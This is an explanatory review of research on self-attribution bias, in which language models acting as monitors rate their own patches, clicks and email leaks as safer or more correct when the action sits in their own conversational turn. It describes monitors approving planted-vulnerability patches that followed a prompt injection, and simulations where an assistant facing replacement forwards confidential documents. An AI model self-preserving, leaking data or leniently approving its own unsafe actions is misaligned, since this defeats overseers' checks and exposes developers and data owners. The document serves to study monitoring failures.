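# How Believing an Action Was Its Own Changes the Way a Model Audits It

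## What it means for a model to audit its own action

A language model that runs as an agent writes code, sends email and operates other software. Developers often have a model check this work, and the checker is frequently the same model that did it. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when it is presented as the rater's own than when the same action is presented with no sign of an author. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) named this effect in *Self-Attribution Bias*, after finding that models graded code and other actions more leniently when these appeared in the model's own turn of a conversation.

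Suppose a developer gives a coding agent a bug report, and the agent reads the relevant files and writes a patch, a set of changes meant to fix the bug. The developer then asks in the same conversation, "Should we merge this?" and the agent answers yes. If the developer had instead pasted the patch into a new conversation and asked the same question, the same model might have answered no. The patch is the same in both conversations, so if the answers differ, one of them must be wrong.

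On GitHub, where many programmers publicly share and review code, AI agents already do something close to auditing their own actions. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) uses the term "closed-loop AI review" for cases where AI agents both contribute a change and review it. Copilot, Codex, Gemini Code Assist and Amazon Q all appear in the study as authors and as reviewers. The term covers only what the data show, so people may also have reviewed the same changes, and an agent that reviews under the same product name may not be working in the conversation where the code was written.

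### What the model has in front of it

A chat model continues a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, describes how a conversation becomes such a sequence. The software stores the conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with a role: "user" for what the person or program sends, "assistant" for the model's replies, and "system" for standing instructions. A template then joins the messages into one string of tokens, usually with special markers that show where each speaker's part begins. To get a reply, the software typically adds the marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model continues from there. Everything in the string is the model's context.

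A model has no separate record of what it wrote. By default, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer's program resends the whole conversation with each request, and the developer can write earlier assistant messages that Claude never produced. So a patch in an assistant turn may be the model's work, another model's or a person's. If the token sequences are identical, the network performs the same computation in all three cases, apart from small numerical noise. Having written the patch can therefore affect the model's response only through where the patch appears in the context, how the surrounding text describes it, what the code itself is like, and the reasoning that led to it, if the software hasn't removed that reasoning.

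A prefill is text that someone else puts into the model's turn as if the model had written it. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for an unfinished assistant message at the end of the conversation, which the model then continues. Claude models newer than the 4.5 generation reject such requests with an error. Researchers also use the word for whole invented replies earlier in the conversation. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested inserted reasoning, inserted opening words of an answer, and a complete earlier reply that the model never gave. The wider sense is more useful for studying self-review, because an experimenter needs an invented earlier reply to make a patch from another source look like the model's own, and Anthropic's interface still accepts such replies.

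### What "believe" stands for

Saying that a model believes it wrote a patch is therefore shorthand for the model treating the patch the way it treats its own output. The model doesn't have to be consciously convinced that it wrote the patch, or even answer the question "Did you write this?" consistently.

There is good reason to define the word this narrowly. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) compared how models continue their own text and other models' text. Chat-trained models had lower entropy on their own text, meaning that they concentrated probability on fewer possible next tokens, although nobody had asked them about authorship. When the researchers asked one model, Llama 3.1 70B, whether someone had prefilled its answer, its judgment depended on a different internal mechanism. A model can therefore process its own text differently from other text without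 using the same mechanism to report whether it wrote it.

Models' behaviour and reports also didn't always match in experiments by Wang and colleagues, who inserted answers that contradicted a model's usual preferences. They then noted whether the model drifted back to its usual answer and whether, when asked, it disowned the inserted text. Claude Opus 4.5 did one without the other in 32 to 40 percent of trials, depending on the kind of insertion. Some models were also more willing to claim authorship of coding sessions that had succeeded than of ones that had failed, so a claim of authorship may be partly a claim to credit. Asking a model whether it believes an action was its own therefore won't settle whether it does. Experiments on self-review instead measure whether the model's rating of the action changes.

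### Cues, origins and monitors

Attribution is explicit when someone tells the model who wrote the patch, as in "you wrote this" or "another model wrote this", and implicit when only the structure of the conversation indicates it, as when the patch appears in the model's own earlier turn. A developer who types "Should we merge this?" right after the agent's reply is using implicit attribution, probably without noticing.

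An action's actual origin can vary independently of its attribution. An action is on-policy when the judging model generated it, and off-policy when another model, a person or the experimenter produced it. If a developer pastes the model's own patch into a user message, the patch is still on-policy but loses the cue that the model wrote it. Placing a human's patch in the assistant turn adds that cue to off-policy work. The distinction can be less clear when the software discards the model's reasoning before asking for a rating, because the patch is still the model's but the context is no longer quite the one in which the model wrote it.

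The baseline rating is the one the model gives when the action appears in the user's message in a new conversation. It is the reference point for measuring bias, but it is not necessarily the correct rating.

A monitor is a model that rates or approves the actions of an acting model. In the patch case, actor and monitor share one conversation. A developer can also run the monitor as a second copy of the same model with its own context. Safety researchers call a monitor untrusted if it might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The typical example is another copy of the actor. Researchers usually worry about collusion, in which the copy recognizes whose action it is reading and deliberately does not report the problem. Khullar and colleagues point out that self-attribution bias could similarly lead a monitor to approve its own bad actions, even if the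 model is not scheming.

### Measuring whether a monitor can tell good from bad

Most of these monitors return a number, such as a correctness rating from 0 to 10. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well these numbers separate good work from bad. It is the fraction of all pairs of one good and one bad item in which the good item has the higher rating, with a tie counting as half. For example, if three working patches get 9, 8 and 6 and two broken ones get 7 and 3, only one of the six pairs is in the wrong order (the 6 and the 7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

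In the code-correctness experiment of Khullar and colleagues, software tests determined which patches worked. The AUROC of the model's ratings was 0.99 when it saw its patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated the patch in a follow-up turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. Given a working patch and a failing one, the model would therefore rank them in the wrong order about 1 time in 100 in a new conversation and about 11 times in 100 in a single reply.

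The share of broken patches that the monitor approves depends on the rating at which the developer decides to merge, so it need not be 11 percent. The AUROC also doesn't change when all ratings shift equally. If a model added one point to the rating of every patch it believed was its own, every pair would keep its order and the AUROC would stay at 0.99, but patches that used to score 6 would now pass a rule of "merge at 7 or above". The AUROC falls only if the ratings of broken patches rise relative to those of working ones. A monitor can have both problems at once, and a study that reports only average ratings, or only the AUROC, can miss one of them.

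### Four effects that look alike

Self-attribution bias is only one possible reason for a model to approve its own broken patch. To test for it, the same judge rates the same patch twice, with a different presumed author each time. The quality of the patch can't explain a difference between the ratings, because the patch hasn't changed.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over others of equal quality, so testing for it requires at least two outputs to compare. Equal quality is hard to establish. A strong model may pick its own answers because they are better, and a confused judge will endorse bad answers whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures only how much more likely a judge is to favour its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from another model. Self-preference can also appear without authorship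 labels. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Revealing authorship reduced the effect by about 8 percent.

Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own output from that of others. This ability is separate from a tendency to favor its own output. A model could identify its own patch among others and still grade it fairly, and a model without the ability could still grade anything in an assistant turn too leniently.

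A model can also miss its own error because it doesn't know better. If it thinks a time limit is in seconds when the software expects milliseconds, it will write the bug and then approve it, even in a new conversation. *Verification Mirage* (2026) provides evidence of such persistent errors. Six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, each in a fresh context and with the source hidden. After adjustment for lenient judges and for errors that fooled everyone, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. The natural explanation is that a model has the same blind spots when it judges as when it answers, though the judges could also have been responding to something familiar in the answers. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) fits the first explanation better. The model it examined readily rejected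 clearly wrong answers but struggled with plausible ones, so its checks depended on plausibility and not only on whether it had produced the answer.

Moving the patch to a new conversation removes the cue that drives self-attribution bias, but it doesn't give the model any knowledge about milliseconds that it lacked before.

### The ideal experiment, and what real ones give up

A clean test of self-attribution bias would start with a model writing patches for a few hundred real bugs. Tests that the model never sees would sort the patches into working and broken. The experimenter would then ask that same model to rate each patch twice, with the patch, the question and the rest of the context identical, and only the presumed author changed. For patch *i* the effect is

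Δ*ᵢ* = rating as own work − rating as work of no stated author

and the experimenter would average Δ separately over the working and the broken patches. (For a risk rating, where lower is better, the bias shows up as a negative Δ.) An equal rise in both groups is general leniency. A larger rise among the broken patches means that the monitor has become worse at its job. Without the tests nobody could tell, since a kinder rating may also be a more accurate one: if the baseline is too harsh on working patches, the bias corrects a mistake.

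Nobody can run exactly this experiment, because researchers can't directly set who the model believes took the action. They can only cue that belief through context, and strengthening the cue tends to change other things too.

Khullar and colleagues come close in their code-correctness experiment, which keeps the judge and the patch the same and uses software tests to determine whether the patch is correct. But to suggest authorship, they move the patch from the user's turn to the assistant's, which also changes the shape of the conversation and the wording of the request. Models may just be more lenient in that format. To check, the researchers had models rate one another's patches in the same formats, and the gap between formats mostly shrank or vanished. This is strong evidence that format alone doesn't explain the gap, though the check compares different patches.

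Changing a single line disturbs far less. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) gave models proposed answers whose correctness the experimenters knew. They changed only the line that named the author: the model itself, another assistant, or nobody. Every other byte had to match. This method doesn't test real authorship, because the experimenters supplied the answers and the model had only their claim about who wrote them.

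Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, crossed the true source with the stated one, so that some labels were true and others false. Their models judged sets of 20 story ingredients that they or other models had picked from a pool of 200 ready-made sentences, which removed writing style as a clue. Because no set of story ingredients is correct, the design can detect whether a label changes a score, but not whether the change makes the score more accurate.

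Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, had models judge edits to drafts they had actually written, where the right decision could be verified. Each draft broke an instruction, such as one to use only capital letters, and a program confirmed that the proposed edit fixed it. The model that wrote the draft accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, while a fresh reviewer judged it with the draft presented neutrally. The study found no detectable effect of authorship. But the fresh reviewer always came from a different model family, and families differ greatly in strictness. Models judging their own drafts rejected about 15 percent of good edits in every family, while reviewers rejected between 9 and 44 percent, depending on whose drafts they were judging. Differences that large between judges could easily hide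 a modest bias or produce a false appearance of one.

Other designs give the cue through an assigned role. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed a model the record of a failed task twice and changed only the system prompt, which cast the model as either the agent that had failed or an outside auditor. The model had to blame either the agent or the circumstances. The researchers had asked for failures with no definite cause, because a role is most likely to affect the verdict when the cause is ambiguous. Neither verdict can therefore be counted as a mistake.

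Researchers can also show a model its own earlier answer, or hide it, before the model chooses again. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) uses this method to look for choice-supportive bias, a term from research on how people come to favour options they have already picked. The answer is the model's own, and the question is the same both times. But hiding the answer removes the content to be judged as well as the sign that the model wrote it, so a model that sticks to a visible answer may be favouring it as its own or may just be copying the text.

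## Experiments that place the action in the model's own turn

*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), a NeurIPS workshop paper, was the first report of self-attribution bias. Researchers asked models to rate the risk of actions such as clicking a link in a phishing email. They then wrote the click into the model's own turn, as if the model had just made it, and asked again. Across 65 high-risk scenarios, the average rating fell from 82 to 61 on a 0–100 scale, although the models had the same information about the email both times.

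In March 2026 Khullar and colleagues extended this work to coding agents and to simulated office assistants that can leak confidential email.

### Three formats for the same patch

In the baseline format, the user describes the bug, provides "a proposed code patch", and asks the model to rate it. In the same-turn format, the user asks the model to write a patch and then rate "your patch", and the model does both in one reply. In the previous-turn format, the patch is in an earlier assistant turn, and the user asks the model to rate "the above patch". All three formats use the same scale. For correctness, the lowest ratings are for patches that don't address the bug or that introduce major errors, and ratings of 9 or 10 are for patches that should pass every test.

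The previous-turn format is the easiest to compare with the baseline because the researchers can use exactly the same text in both. They save the patch the model wrote and prefill it as the model's turn, so the patch is still on-policy, but any reasoning that led to it is missing.

In their methods section, Khullar and colleagues describe the same-turn format as one uninterrupted reply in which the model writes and rates the patch, but in their limitations section they mention patches from runs in which the model was not asked for a rating. These patches would be slightly off-policy, and Khullar and colleagues think this may have made the measured effect smaller than the real one.

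The ratings changed little when the researchers reworded the baseline to tell the model that another model had written the patch, or to ask it to judge objectively or fairly. Telling the model outright that it was the author also changed the ratings only slightly.

The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o, three sizes of GPT-5 and two sizes of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. This list has eleven models, although the paper gives the total as ten. GPT-4o is missing from the paper's ranking of models on the essay task.

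### What the models rated

| Task | Source of the actions | What the model gives | Evidence of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches for real bugs | The tested models | Correctness rating | Software tests |
| Patches that followed a planted instruction | The tested models | Risk rating, or a decision on approval | Every patch has a planted vulnerability |
| 200 computer-use scenarios | The experimenters | Risk rating | The researchers' own risk estimates |
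| Leaks of confidential email | The tested models | Risk rating | The leak itself, but no numerical label |
| Essays and moral dilemmas | Varies by experiment | Harmfulness rating | None |
| Multiple-choice questions | The model's choice of an option | Rating of every option | An answer key for some questions |

The bugs come from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source projects, each with tests that a correct fix should pass. The researchers picked bugs that a weaker model, Llama 70B, had failed to fix, because nearly every patch for an easy bug would work and a monitor would have few broken ones to catch.

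For the second task, the researchers planted comments in the project's files that looked like notes from a maintainer and asked for unsafe code, such as insecure ways to run system commands or build database queries. In a prompt injection like this, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, hoping the model follows them. The researchers kept only the patches in which the model had done so, so the experiment measures whether a model notices the vulnerability afterwards, not how often models follow the planted instructions.

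Half of the computer-use scenarios involve phishing or other scam emails. The rest include fake technical support, malware pop-ups and some legitimate system notifications. The email leaks come from *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of simulations that Lynch and colleagues published in 2025. In these, an AI assistant processes a company's email, learns that it may be replaced, and can forward confidential documents to outsiders.

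### Broken patches gain the most

Higher ratings of broken patches account for most of the fall in AUROC on the real bugs, from 0.99 in the baseline format to 0.92 and 0.89 in the own-turn formats. Khullar and colleagues' plot of the ratings of patches by GPT-5 shows that the own-turn formats raised the ratings of failing patches more than those of working ones. The scale may be part of the reason, since a working patch with a baseline rating of 9 can gain only one point, while a broken patch with a 4 can gain six. Whatever the reason, the ratings of the two groups are closer together, which makes it harder for a developer to tell working patches from broken ones.

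When the patches came from another model, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both own-turn formats. It isn't clear which models this comparison involves. The text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor, but the figure caption describes GPT-5 rating its own patches on-policy and Claude Sonnet 4 rating those same patches off-policy. The comparison therefore changed only the patches if the text is right, or only the monitor if the caption is right.

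Neither change explains the drop, even though the AUROC can depend on how hard the patches are to judge and how good the monitor is at judging. The monitor's AUROC for its own, on-policy patches was also 0.99 in the baseline format, and it fell when those patches appeared in the monitor's own turn.

The previous-turn figures are safer to rely on. Khullar and colleagues report an off-policy 0.99 for the same-turn format, but they write elsewhere that they leave out same-turn results for off-policy actions because they can't insert an action into the middle of a reasoning model's reply. They don't explain this apparent inconsistency.

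### Approvals and reversals

Own-turn formats lowered the risk ratings of patches with planted vulnerabilities and made monitors more likely to approve them. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve such a patch. That could mean a rise from 1 to 5 percent or from 15 to 75 percent, a difference that would matter to anyone running the monitor. Because the figure comes from only one setting, it is better evidence of how large the effect can be than of how large it usually is.

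Neither of the two own-turn formats consistently produces the stronger bias. The AUROC on real bugs was lowest in the same-turn format, but approvals of insecure patches rose most in the previous-turn format. In the workshop paper's summary of the computer-use results, the average risk rating fell by 20.4 points in the previous-turn format and 15.6 in the same-turn format, although the paper's text describes the same-turn effect as the strongest. Khullar and colleagues conclude that the bias is strongest when a model acts and rates in the same turn, but this is true of only some of their tasks.

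Averages can also hide much larger changes in single cases. In the simulation with confidential email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a real leak a risk rating of 9 or 10 in the baseline format and 0 in an own-turn format. Reversals like this were rare, but they were 5 to 10 times as common as reversals in the other direction. Noise alone would produce both kinds about equally often, so it is a poor explanation. If a developer uses the rating to decide whether to block an action, a single reversal is enough to let a leak through.

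Letting Claude Sonnet 4 use more tokens for hidden reasoning in the code-risk task did not consistently reduce the bias. The bias weakened with longer reasoning in some cases, and the researchers suggest this may be because the interaction became more off-policy. That would make sense if the missing reasoning matters, because the more a model reasoned before writing a patch, the less the patch alone resembles the context in which the model wrote it.

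### When models rate one another's patches

Khullar and colleagues built a grid to separate the effect of the format from that of authorship, with a row for each model as rater and a column for each model as author. Each cell shows how much the average rating rises from the baseline format to an own-turn format. On the diagonal, the rater and author are the same model, so the rise is the self-attribution bias on the model's own work. In the other cells, the researchers put another model's patch in the rater's turn.

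The high values are mostly on the diagonal for the correctness of patches, their security risk, and short stories that the models wrote in response to moral dilemmas from Reddit. If the format alone made a rater generous, its whole row would be high. For some models, a bias also appears off the diagonal in the security and story tasks.

Outside evidence also counts against a general preference for whatever is in the assistant's turn. In *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, Pan, Fan and colleagues measured whether 52 models rely more on information from the user or from their own earlier turns. The commercial models favored the user to varying degrees, and the open-weight models trained to follow instructions did so significantly. On its own, that tendency would make a model trust a patch more when it is in the user's message, but models are more trusting of their own patches.

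The grids of changes leave one question open. They show that a model's rating of its own patch rises in the own-turn format, but not whether it ends up higher than its rating of other models' patches. A reader of Khullar and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong asked about this and proposed a fair way to compare. Let *S*(*A*, *B*) be the average suspicion that monitor *A* shows toward the actions of model *B*. For two models *M* and *N*, compare

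[*S*(*M*, *M*) + *S*(*N*, *N*)] / 2 with [*S*(*M*, *N*) + *S*(*N*, *M*)] / 2.

Each side includes each monitor once and each author once, so if *M* is a strict monitor, or *N* writes suspicious code, both sides rise by the same amount. The remaining difference between the sides is the effect of a monitor judging its own work.

In Khullar and colleagues' grids of ratings, models in the baseline format rated their own patches about the same as other models' patches. The leniency appeared when the patches were in the rater's own turn. So on code, leniency seems to require both that the model wrote the patch and that the patch appears in its own turn. A model that liked its own coding style would have favoured its patches in the baseline format too.

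The computer-use scenarios don't fit this pattern. The experimenters supplied all 200 actions, and the ratings still shifted. One possible reason is that a patch is long enough to carry many signs of its author, while a click on a link looks the same whoever makes it, so a model has little reason to treat an inserted click as foreign. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a similar result with very short texts. A model did not correct an inserted "1 + 1 = 3" in its own turn but did correct it in a user's message. Models may still notice that some actions are not theirs. Wang and colleagues tested this by asking eight models whether someone had tampered with their earlier turns. If models do notice, the bias on real actions could be larger than the bias measured in the computer-use experiment.

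### Why a threshold set on other models' patches fails

Before relying on a monitor, a developer usually tests it on a fixed set of actions with known outcomes. The set is reusable and makes it easy to compare monitors. But its actions typically come from other models or from people, and the bias on code is weak or absent for such actions.

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate what can go wrong. Suppose that a monitor's ratings of broken patches follow a normal distribution with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and that the developer merges any patch rated 7 or more. That threshold is two standard deviations above the mean, so the developer merges 2.3 percent of broken patches. If the monitor then rates its own patches in its own turn, and its mean rating for broken ones rises to 5.5, the threshold is only one standard deviation above the mean, and the developer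 merges 15.9 percent of them.

The developer would have had no warning from the test, even if it used the own-turn format. With another model's patches in that format, the ratings stay close to the baseline, and the test gives an estimate of 2.3 percent. That estimate is correct for other models' patches but wrong for the monitor's own work, and adding more patches from other models would only make it more precise.

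The example also shows why a small fall in the AUROC can matter so much. Suppose that ratings of working patches are normal with a mean of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and don't change with the format. For two normal distributions the AUROC is

AUROC = Φ((μ_w − μ_b) / √(σ_w² + σ_b²)),

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for working (w) and broken (b) patches, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. The AUROC is 0.99 before the shift and 0.95 after it. That looks like a modest loss, yet the number of broken patches that get through has risen sevenfold. Even the fivefold rise in approvals that Khullar and colleagues found would need a shift of only about 1.2 points under these assumptions.

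The developer could raise the threshold to 8.5, which would bring the share of broken patches that pass back to 2.3 percent. But the share of working patches that pass would fall from 93 to 50 percent. When the scores of working and broken patches have moved closer together, a new threshold can only reduce one kind of mistake by increasing the other.

Real ratings are usually whole numbers and can't go above 10, so the normal curves are only approximate, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. A developer who plans to use an own-turn format needs to test it on the monitor's own actions, as studies of confessions (a model's reports on its own conduct) already do. Own-turn formats are still tempting because a follow-up question is simple to add and the software can reuse computation from the conversation. Rating the action in a new context mostly avoids the problem.

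### Essays and multiple-choice questions

Results outside coding and computer use are weaker, and one seems to contradict the rest. In an off-policy experiment, ten models rated the harmfulness of essays with and without the own-turn framing. Khullar and colleagues rank the models by their average shift, from "self-sycophantic" to "self-critical". Three became more lenient: Claude 3.5 Haiku (+0.74 points), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.54) and GPT-OSS-20B (+0.10). The other seven became harsher, from GPT-5 mini at −0.15 to Gemma 3 27B at −2.42. The average shift across all ten is about half a point toward harshness.

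This is substantial evidence against a general bias if the signs are correct, but they may be reversed. For security risk, the same paper defines the shift as the own-turn rating minus the baseline rating, so a negative number means a model rates its own work as less risky. If the essay figures follow that rule, seven of the ten models became more lenient.

Other parts of the paper fit this second reading better. The text describes lenient shifts on essays as more common than harsh ones. According to a figure caption, smaller and open-weight models tend to show larger shifts, and the two numbers furthest from zero in the ranking, both negative, belong to Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5 nano. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* contains the same ten numbers. In its summary table, 57 percent of previous-turn ratings on the ethics task move toward leniency and 15 percent toward harshness,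 though its text puts the lenient share at about a third. Seven models could still have become harsher on average if their harsh shifts were much larger than their lenient ones, but that seems less likely than a labelling mistake.

The two versions also differ on where the essays came from. The workshop paper says the models wrote them themselves, while the later paper calls the experiment off-policy. The ranking is weak evidence for either side because both the direction of the shift and the source of the essays are in doubt.

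The multiple-choice experiments use a more careful control. A model rates every option, chooses one, and then rates them all again. Its rating of the chosen option might rise merely because that option now appears in the conversation as an answer, so the researchers also present the other options as the answer and check whether their ratings rise as much. They count as bias only the extra rise for the option the model actually chose.

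The models favoured their own choices. In the workshop paper's same-turn results on factual questions, 65 percent of ratings moved in favour of the chosen answer and 30 percent moved against it. The test also included 1,000 artificial questions with no valid answer, and models became highly confident in their chosen option on these too. Working out the right answer could explain a higher rating on an ordinary question, but not on these, where every option is wrong.

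The result was milder for questions with free-form answers. Models raised the rating of their own answer in 34 percent of cases, lowered it in 16 percent and left it unchanged in half. The average gain was just under one point out of ten.

### Other explanations for the shift

Another reader of the LessWrong post wondered how much of the effect comes from the action appearing in the context twice, once when the model produces it and again when the model is asked to rate it. A model might trust a text more just because it has appeared before. The previous-turn prompt that Khullar and colleagues print for code correctness contains the patch only once, but they describe the general method as one where the action is "resurfaced" for rating, so other tasks may have repeated it. Repetition is unlikely to explain the results on code, because another model's patch would have appeared just as often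 in the same format, and the bias for those patches was mostly small.

The same reader also asked about the lead-up to the action. An agent that followed a planted comment may still have it in context when reviewing the patch. If the comment looks like a maintainer's request, the unsafe code may look authorized. In the email simulation, the lead-up includes a threat to replace the assistant, which could make a leak seem more understandable. A monitor in a new conversation might judge more harshly because it lacks this background, rather than because it no longer sees the action as its own.

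The comparison between models helps here too, provided that the lead-up was the same for every author's patch. But the paper's grids cover only code and stories, so they can't rule out an effect of the lead-up in the email leaks, where some of the largest reversals occurred.

The computer-use task has two further weaknesses. In the baseline, the model judges an action it might take, while in the own-turn formats it judges one it has apparently already taken. People can reasonably give different answers to "How risky would this be?" and "How risky was that?", especially if nothing bad seems to have happened in between. The researchers also left out cases where the model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action or substituted a safer one. The model may have been most alert to the danger in those cases, so leaving them out could make models look more lenient than they would if all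 cases were included.

The scenarios are also short. Khullar and colleagues did not test long agent sessions, or sessions in which software summarizes earlier steps to save space. It is hard to predict how these conditions would affect the bias. It might be stronger in long sessions, which contain much more of the model's own text, but summarizing might weaken it by removing the original wording.

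### How reliable the correct answers are

Only the task with real bugs directly tests whether a monitor has become worse at telling good actions from bad ones. The planted-vulnerability task contains only bad patches, so it can show leniency but not how the monitor would treat safe patches. The computer-use scenarios use the researchers' own judgment as the standard.

Even software tests can pass broken patches. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that some patches that had passed the original tests in two versions of SWE-bench failed stronger ones. Some patches labeled as working in the experiment on self-attribution bias may therefore be broken. This doesn't explain why the AUROC fell, because the patches and their labels were the same in every format. But it makes the baseline of 0.99 more surprising, since correctly giving those patches low ratings would have lowered a monitor's AUROC.

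Other work suggests that judging patches by reading them is usually harder. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), models given a problem, a patch and a known correct solution in a single request correctly judged whether the patch was equivalent to the solution 80 to 87 percent of the time. That paper measured accuracy rather than AUROC and used different patches, but the monitors in the baseline format ranked almost every pair of patches correctly without a correct solution to compare them with.

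A reader on LessWrong also noticed that almost all the other models rated GPT-5's patches lower than those of GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect baseline. Perhaps GPT-5 really did worse on this selection of bugs. If not, the ratings must be much better at separating working from broken patches within one model's output than at comparing quality between models. The fall from 0.99 is good evidence that the format matters, but its exact size may not carry over to patches that are harder to judge, where a monitor would start from a lower baseline.

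### Evidence from other models

The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out in August 2025. No published study appears to have repeated the own-turn formats on later models, so it is unknown whether newer training has reduced the bias. The closest evidence comes from Chae and colleagues, who tested ten judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that all of them gave higher scores under a "self" label than under an "other" label.

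The experiment by Guey and Bougault on corrections to a model's own drafts is closer in design, although it used older and smaller models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. A model biased toward its own work should reject more valid corrections than a fresh reviewer would. Across 85 drafts, models rejected 15.3 percent of valid corrections to their own drafts, while fresh reviewers rejected 20.4 percent. The difference of −5.1 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7) is compatible with no effect, and the estimate is in the opposite direction from the one this bias would produce.

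When authors did reject a correction, they almost always named a flaw in it. For example, one objected that the edit added a required name to a limerick but spoiled its rhyme scheme. Only one of the 39 rejections was based on simply preferring the original.

This result limits how far the findings on code extend, but it doesn't overturn them. Guey and Bougault estimate that their study could have missed effects smaller than about 13 points. Their task was also easier than reviewing a patch, because the model was given a specific improvement and only had to accept it, whereas a model that reviews its own patch has to find the fault without help.

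## Experiments that change only the stated author

In label experiments, the work stays in the same place in the conversation, and the experimenter changes only a short statement of who produced it. This avoids the main weakness of the own-turn formats, which also change the structure of the conversation. If the ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the statement must be the cause.

Two studies reached conclusions that seem to conflict, but their numerical results differ much less. Chae and colleagues found that a label was enough to bias all ten of their judges, whereas Khullar and colleagues found that stating the author made little difference. The two studies used different scales and compared different labels.

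### Judging work that has no writing style

Chae and colleagues used ready-made sentences as story ingredients, so writing style couldn't reveal which model picked them. Each sentence describes an event, a character, a setting or a style. The ten models each put together 30 sets of ingredients, 300 in all, and then scored every set from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (how much the ingredients depend on one another) and "tellability" (whether the story would have a point worth telling).

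The sets still carried traces of the models that picked them. A simple classifier that compared each set with the five most similar sets identified the model that picked it 50.7 percent of the time, against 10 percent for chance. It identified all 30 of GPT-5.5's sets but only 3 of the 30 from Mistral Large 3. So a judge could still favor sets that resemble its own picks, even without any prose to go by.

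In the first experiment, the sets had no labels, and each judge scored all 300 of them three times. Seven of the ten judges scored their own sets higher on average than other models' sets. The gap was largest for Kimi K2.6, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also scored Kimi's sets highly. Grok 4.3 and the smaller of two Qwen models scored their own sets well below other models' sets.

To separate favoritism from quality, the researchers fitted a regression:

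score = β₀ + β_S · own + judge + picker + set

Here "own" is 1 if the judge picked the set and 0 if another model did. The last three terms adjust for how strict each judge is, how good each model's sets generally are, and how good the particular set is. β_S is the extra score judges give their own sets, beyond what strictness and quality would predict.

With all ten judges, β_S was +0.18. Two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, each used two neighboring scores for at least 81 percent of their ratings on each dimension. Without these two, β_S fell to +0.003 (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to +0.06). A judge that scores everything alike can look biased in this regression without favoring anything. If the other judges rate its sets poorly, the regression predicts that it will also give them a low score, so its usual score looks generous.

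Chae and colleagues conclude that self-preference disappears when judges don't know the author. The figure of +0.003 makes this look more certain than it is. When they kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them, the estimate was again +0.18, with an interval from −0.08 to +0.44. The effect varied widely between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The judges show no clear shared bias, but some may well favor their own sets while others mark theirs down.

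### True and false labels

For the second experiment, the researchers built 40 pairs of sets for each judge. Each pair had one set that the judge had picked and one from another model, and the judge had scored the two almost equally in the first experiment. Their overall averages could differ by at most 0.25 points, and their scores on any one dimension by at most 1 point.

The judge then scored each set again, one at a time, under both of two labels. One label described the set as "your own selection" and the other said it came from "another language model". Neither named a particular model, and each label was false half the time. With three repetitions, this came to 4,800 evaluations, which gave these average scores:

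| | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Picked by the judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Picked by another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The regression for this experiment was

score = β₀ + β_L · label + β_A · actual + β_LA · (label × actual) + judge + set

where "label" is 1 if the prompt calls the set the judge's own, and "actual" is 1 if the judge really picked it. The table gives the estimates almost directly:

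- The effect of the label is β_L = 4.91 − 4.48 = +0.43.
- The effect of the true source is β_A = 4.50 − 4.48 = +0.02.
- The extra effect of a label that is true is β_LA = (4.92 − 4.50) − (4.91 − 4.48) = −0.01.

Only the effect of the label was statistically significant. Leaving out the two judges that barely distinguished between sets raised it slightly, to +0.47.

The researchers chose pairs of sets that the judge had scored alike, so the near-zero effect of the true source mainly confirms that the matching worked. It is not evidence that judges score their own work the same way as other work. The effect of the label doesn't depend on the matching, because every set appears under both labels and serves as its own control.

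The label raised dimensionality by 0.57 points and originality by 0.53, but tellability by only 0.32 and coherence by 0.29. Perhaps it affected coherence less because a judge can point to two ingredients that contradict each other, while originality is closer to a matter of taste. If so, labels might matter less for work with a checkable right answer, such as code, though Chae and colleagues don't settle this.

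### Higher scores for "own" or lower scores for "other"

Roughly two thirds of the 0.43-point gap between the two labels came from judges scoring work lower when it was labeled as another model's. Compared with the unlabeled scores from the first experiment, the "another language model" label lowered scores by about 0.28 points and the "own" label raised them by about 0.15, averaged over the ten judges.

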